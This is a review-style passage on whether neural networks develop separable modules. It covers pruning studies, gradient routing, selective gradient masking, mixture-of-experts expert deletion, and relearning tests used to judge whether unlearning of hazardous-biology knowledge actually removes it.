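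Limited capacity can encourage a network to reuse one operator, as well as to tangle different ones. In another experiment, a network learned to read handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. Only the first layer needed to change between tasks. The experimenters let the network relearn that layer each time and froze the other weights that earlier tasks had used. The network mostly used fresh weights for each task until few were left, and only then shared the old ones.

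### Subroutines found by pruning

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for separate parts inside a single task. They showed a network four images, each containing two shapes. In three of the images one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick out the fourth. It could do this by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by learning one template for the combination.

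Researchers trained a mask to find the weights for "inside" and tested those weights alone, then deleted them and tested the rest of the network. If the network uses separate weights to check "inside" and "touching", the "inside" weights alone should detect images that break the "inside" rule but not those that break the "touching" rule, and the rest of the network should do the reverse. The researchers repeated this with other pairs of visual rules, and with grammatical rules in BERT-Small, a language model with four layers.

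Most results went in the expected direction, but some of the separation was unconvincing. When the rules were about touching and the number of shapes, the network had a small removable part for touching but seemed to spread its handling of number more widely. Because a mask can create a function the network never used, Lepori and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights. Three sets of results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from these controls.

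Starting from a pretrained model made the separation more reliable for language but not for images. Perhaps a model pretrained on a lot of text already has a reusable way to represent singular and plural, though the experiment doesn't test this. The experiment supports the first property of a factored network but leaves the second untested, because it doesn't check whether the part for "inside" would work in a different task.

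### Skills that depend on one another

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses a task that shows that the pressure to reuse skills can be strong yet do little to separate them. Each input has a few switches and a string of bits, and each switch has its own four bits in the string. When only one switch is on, the network must decide whether that switch's bits contain an odd number of 1s. When four switches are on, it must decide this for all 16 of their bits together.

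The combined problem is easy for a network that can already solve the simple ones, because the total is odd exactly when an odd number of the four simple answers are "odd". When the training data included the simple problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one, but none of 40 learned it from the combined problem alone, even after 2 billion examples. If the successful networks build on the simple skills, as Michaud and colleagues suggest, deleting a simple skill would also delete the combined one, but an engineer might be able to delete the combined skill and keep the simple ones.

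They then trained networks on two families of problems with no switches or bits in common. It's hard to think of a task that divides more cleanly into parts. To isolate the first family's combined problem, they removed the neurons that mattered least for it and briefly retrained the network on it. Even when they pruned as far as they could without losing the first skill, a little training often brought back some of the second. The two skills were more entangled in some networks than in others, depending on the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning permanently removed the second skill.

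A penalty on the weights, called group lasso, made the skills easier to separate. It treats all the weights of a neuron as one group $g$ and adds up the lengths of the groups:

$$R = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

The penalty is 5 for a neuron with weights of 3 and 4, but 7 in total if those weights are in separate neurons. It therefore favors concentrating a skill in a few neurons. After training with this penalty for 10,000 steps on the first family's combined problem, Michaud and colleagues could prune more neurons, and they could not recover the second family's skill at any level of pruning. But this training included no examples of the second family, so the penalty was erasing that skill as well as concentrating the first. The result therefore doesn't show that the original network had a hidden division between the two skills.

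Michaud and colleagues tried to keep only the parts of Llama 3.2 1B needed to predict Python code. After moderate retraining, removing random parts worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python. Han and colleagues did find neurons for formal reasoning, but they removed the most important 0.1 percent of neurons without retraining, whereas Michaud and colleagues removed large shares of the model and then retrained it. Both results could hold if a model has a few crucial neurons for code but spreads most of the computation across many parts. Michaud and colleagues also used a simple pruning method and did not measure what the pruned models had lost outside Python.

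### Six independent relations

Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, ran a similar test on relations. They trained a 31-million-parameter transformer on invented facts about 120,000 subjects. Each subject had six relations, and they drew the answer for each relation at random from 400 possibilities. The answer for one relation therefore gave no information about the answer for another, so nothing in the data would lead the network to mix the relations.

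They then fine-tuned the model to give the same answer to every question about one relation. A network with a removable selector for that relation could have learned this with a small change, by ignoring the subject whenever the relation came up. But accuracy on the other five relations fell from about 95 percent to between 70 and 80 percent, even though half of the fine-tuning examples were reminders of those relations. They also patched activations from one run into another and found no sign that the model used different layers for different relations.

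This is some of the most direct evidence that independent relations in the data need not produce separable relations in the network. But Iofinova and Alistarh chose the number of subjects so that the model could only just learn them all, and a model with spare capacity might keep relations more separate. Fine-tuning is also an imprecise way to remove information, so some of the damage may come from the method.

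### Penalising connections between clusters

If ordinary training doesn't reliably separate functions, developers can change the training. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons on either side of a weight matrix into clusters and measured how much of the weight stays within a cluster:

$$C = \frac{\text{sum of squared weights within clusters}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}}$$

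With two clusters, random weights would give a $C$ of 0.5. An ordinary image classifier reached only about 0.6, even when an algorithm searched for good clusters. Golechha and colleagues then trained networks with a reward for a high $C$. A one-layer transformer trained this way solved modular addition perfectly with no weights between clusters.

The clusters did not specialise in tasks any more than before. In an image classifier with four clusters, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but dividing an ordinary network also produced clusters that were necessary and sufficient for some labels. In a Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialised, and the model did worse than one trained without the penalty. In about 80 percent of cases in GPT-2, no single cluster could make the right prediction.

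The reward depends only on the weights, so four disconnected clusters can each do a quarter of every task. In the GPT-2 experiment the reward also applied only to the MLPs, so attention layers could still mix the clusters' outputs. The training did have one benefit for interpretability. The smallest circuits for recognising each kind of image had on average 61 percent more parameters in the ordinary classifier than in the clustered one, though smaller circuits are not necessarily separable.

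### Routing gradients by topic

To make parts match functions, training needs some information about the functions. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, supplied it by choosing which weights each example could change. If $a$ is a layer's output and $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros, the method replaces $a$ with

$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks the gradient. The prediction is therefore unchanged, but the example trains only the weights that feed the unmasked entries. After training, an engineer can delete the region reserved for a topic.

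The experiment routed just 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a transformer with 0.7 billion parameters. The table shows how much the loss rose after those neurons were deleted, and after brief retraining that included two of the hazardous-biology texts.

| | Deletion alone | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous-biology texts | +1.69 | +0.18 |
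| Ordinary web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Deletion alone hurt performance on ordinary text more than on biology, so the region was not separable by the usual ablation test. The selectivity appeared only after the model had recovered from the deletion. Cloud and colleagues emphasise this later result, shown in the second column, where the damage to biology is six times as large as the damage to ordinary text.

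The result in the second column was nearly the same when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so the region had learned more than those words. They call this absorption. Once the region contains useful features for virology, those features also help with related unlabelled text. This lowers the error on that text, which reduces the pressure to learn the same features elsewhere. It is the same pressure for reuse as before, but the developer has chosen the starting point. Absorption requires the region to be active on unlabelled text, and it did not occur when they gave labelled and unlabelled stories entirely separate MLPs.

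*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking. Text labelled as covering the unwanted topic can change only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, the method sets the reserved weights to zero so the model learns to work without them. The remaining text, which may include unlabelled examples of the topic, trains the model as usual.

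Researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, deliberately leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

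They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, having reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Preserving general knowledge took about 5 or 6 percent more computation. The model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment was worse than that of a model trained without biology articles, but better than that of one trained without articles on biology or those three subjects.

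*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules around a shared core, so that one model can serve users with different permissions. Training the core on a module's topic as well makes the model better at that topic but makes the module less separable. According to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the largest models trained with gradient routing so far have 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning.

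### Experts as modules

Mixture-of-experts language models are already divided into parts. Each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A developer can delete one expert without changing the others, so if experts corresponded to domains such as mathematics or law, removing the model's knowledge of a domain would be easy.

Researchers disagree about whether the experts in mixture-of-experts models are separable modules. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that they are, based on the kinds of text routed to each expert and the kinds of words it promotes. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) objects that routing doesn't establish what the output depends on. In a model that uses 8 of 128 experts per token, the researchers grouped experts into families by routing and recorded in advance what each family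 should do. They then compared deleting each family with deleting the same number of random experts, and found that only one family was a module.

The two findings are compatible if experts specialize in some domains but also contribute to others. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) gives some support for this. Between 13 and 23 percent of experts held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons that mattered for only one domain. But those experts also served other domains, so deleting one would remove more than its specialty.

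In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added new experts for the knowledge they wanted to remove. They copied the experts that the model used much more for hazardous text than for general text, and weakened the originals. Further training on hazardous text could change only the copies and the router, while the model had to process general text without the copies. Two extra penalties trained the router to send the two kinds of text to different experts. Unlike gradient routing during pretraining, this method works on a model that has already learned the material.

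In a version of Qwen3.5, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed accuracy on a general knowledge test by less than 3 points. Some hazardous knowledge stayed in the original experts and in shared parts such as attention, so Jin and colleagues finished with a light round of conventional unlearning.

### Relearning as a test of deletion

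Relearning speed can help show whether a removal deleted knowledge or only blocked access to it. A little training may restore a disabled selector, but a model has to relearn deleted facts from text. The natural baseline is how quickly a model that never saw the material learns it.

Shilov and colleagues made this comparison for the Wikipedia models. They fine-tuned each one on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. They also included a model that had learned biology normally and then undergone RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representations of unwanted text.

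| How the model came to lack biology | Steps to regain it | Biology tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 50 | 13 |
| Training without biology articles | 325 | 85 |
| Training without articles on biology or neighbouring subjects | 350 | 92 |
| Gradient masking and deletion | 350 | 92 |

The model treated with RMU relearned biology seven times as fast as the masked model did after its reserved weights were deleted, which suggests that RMU had left most of the first model's biology knowledge in place. The deleted weights seem to have contained nearly everything the masked model knew about biology beyond what it could learn from other articles.

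Slow relearning can also mean that removing knowledge damaged the model's general ability to learn. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models that they had trained for less time, so that general performance matched. In the later stages, the masked model relearned at about the same rate as one of these, so it still behaved like a model that had not seen biology articles. The earlier version of gradient routing did less well. Cloud and colleagues tested it on small models trained on children's stories, with every unwanted story labelled, and found that it resisted relearning no better than RMU once they allowed for its general loss of performance.

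Fast relearning is also ambiguous when the new training text contains the answers, because a model that knows a lot of chemistry may learn biology quickly. A better test uses training text that doesn't teach the missing facts. Jin and colleagues came closer to this by fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of standard training data. The score of a Qwen3.5 model that had undergone RMU rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent on the hazardous-biology questions, close to the original model's 83.2 percent. The score of the model with removable experts rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 percent.

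However, their procedure puts the removable experts back before this fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so any hazardous knowledge that returns can collect in the experts and be deleted with them. That is useful to a developer who wants to keep training a model before releasing it, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if an outsider downloaded the model without those experts and fine-tuned it.

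Iofinova and Alistarh tested for surviving knowledge without relearning. In one version of their data, two relations always had matching answers, so knowing one was enough to work out the other. After they used full fine-tuning to make the model forget the first relation, it still answered almost every question about the second. The information was still in the network, although the model no longer gave it when asked about the first relation.

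Separation imposed during training has held up better than conventional unlearning in the larger tests, but someone must decide in advance what to separate and label at least some of the text. So far the labels have mostly marked topics and languages. A developer could route every answer about capitals to one region of the network and every answer about currencies to another, though the early layers might still add both facts to the vector for France before the model processes the question. Success would show that a network can have a removable part for "capital of", but it wouldn't show that ordinary training was likely to produce one.
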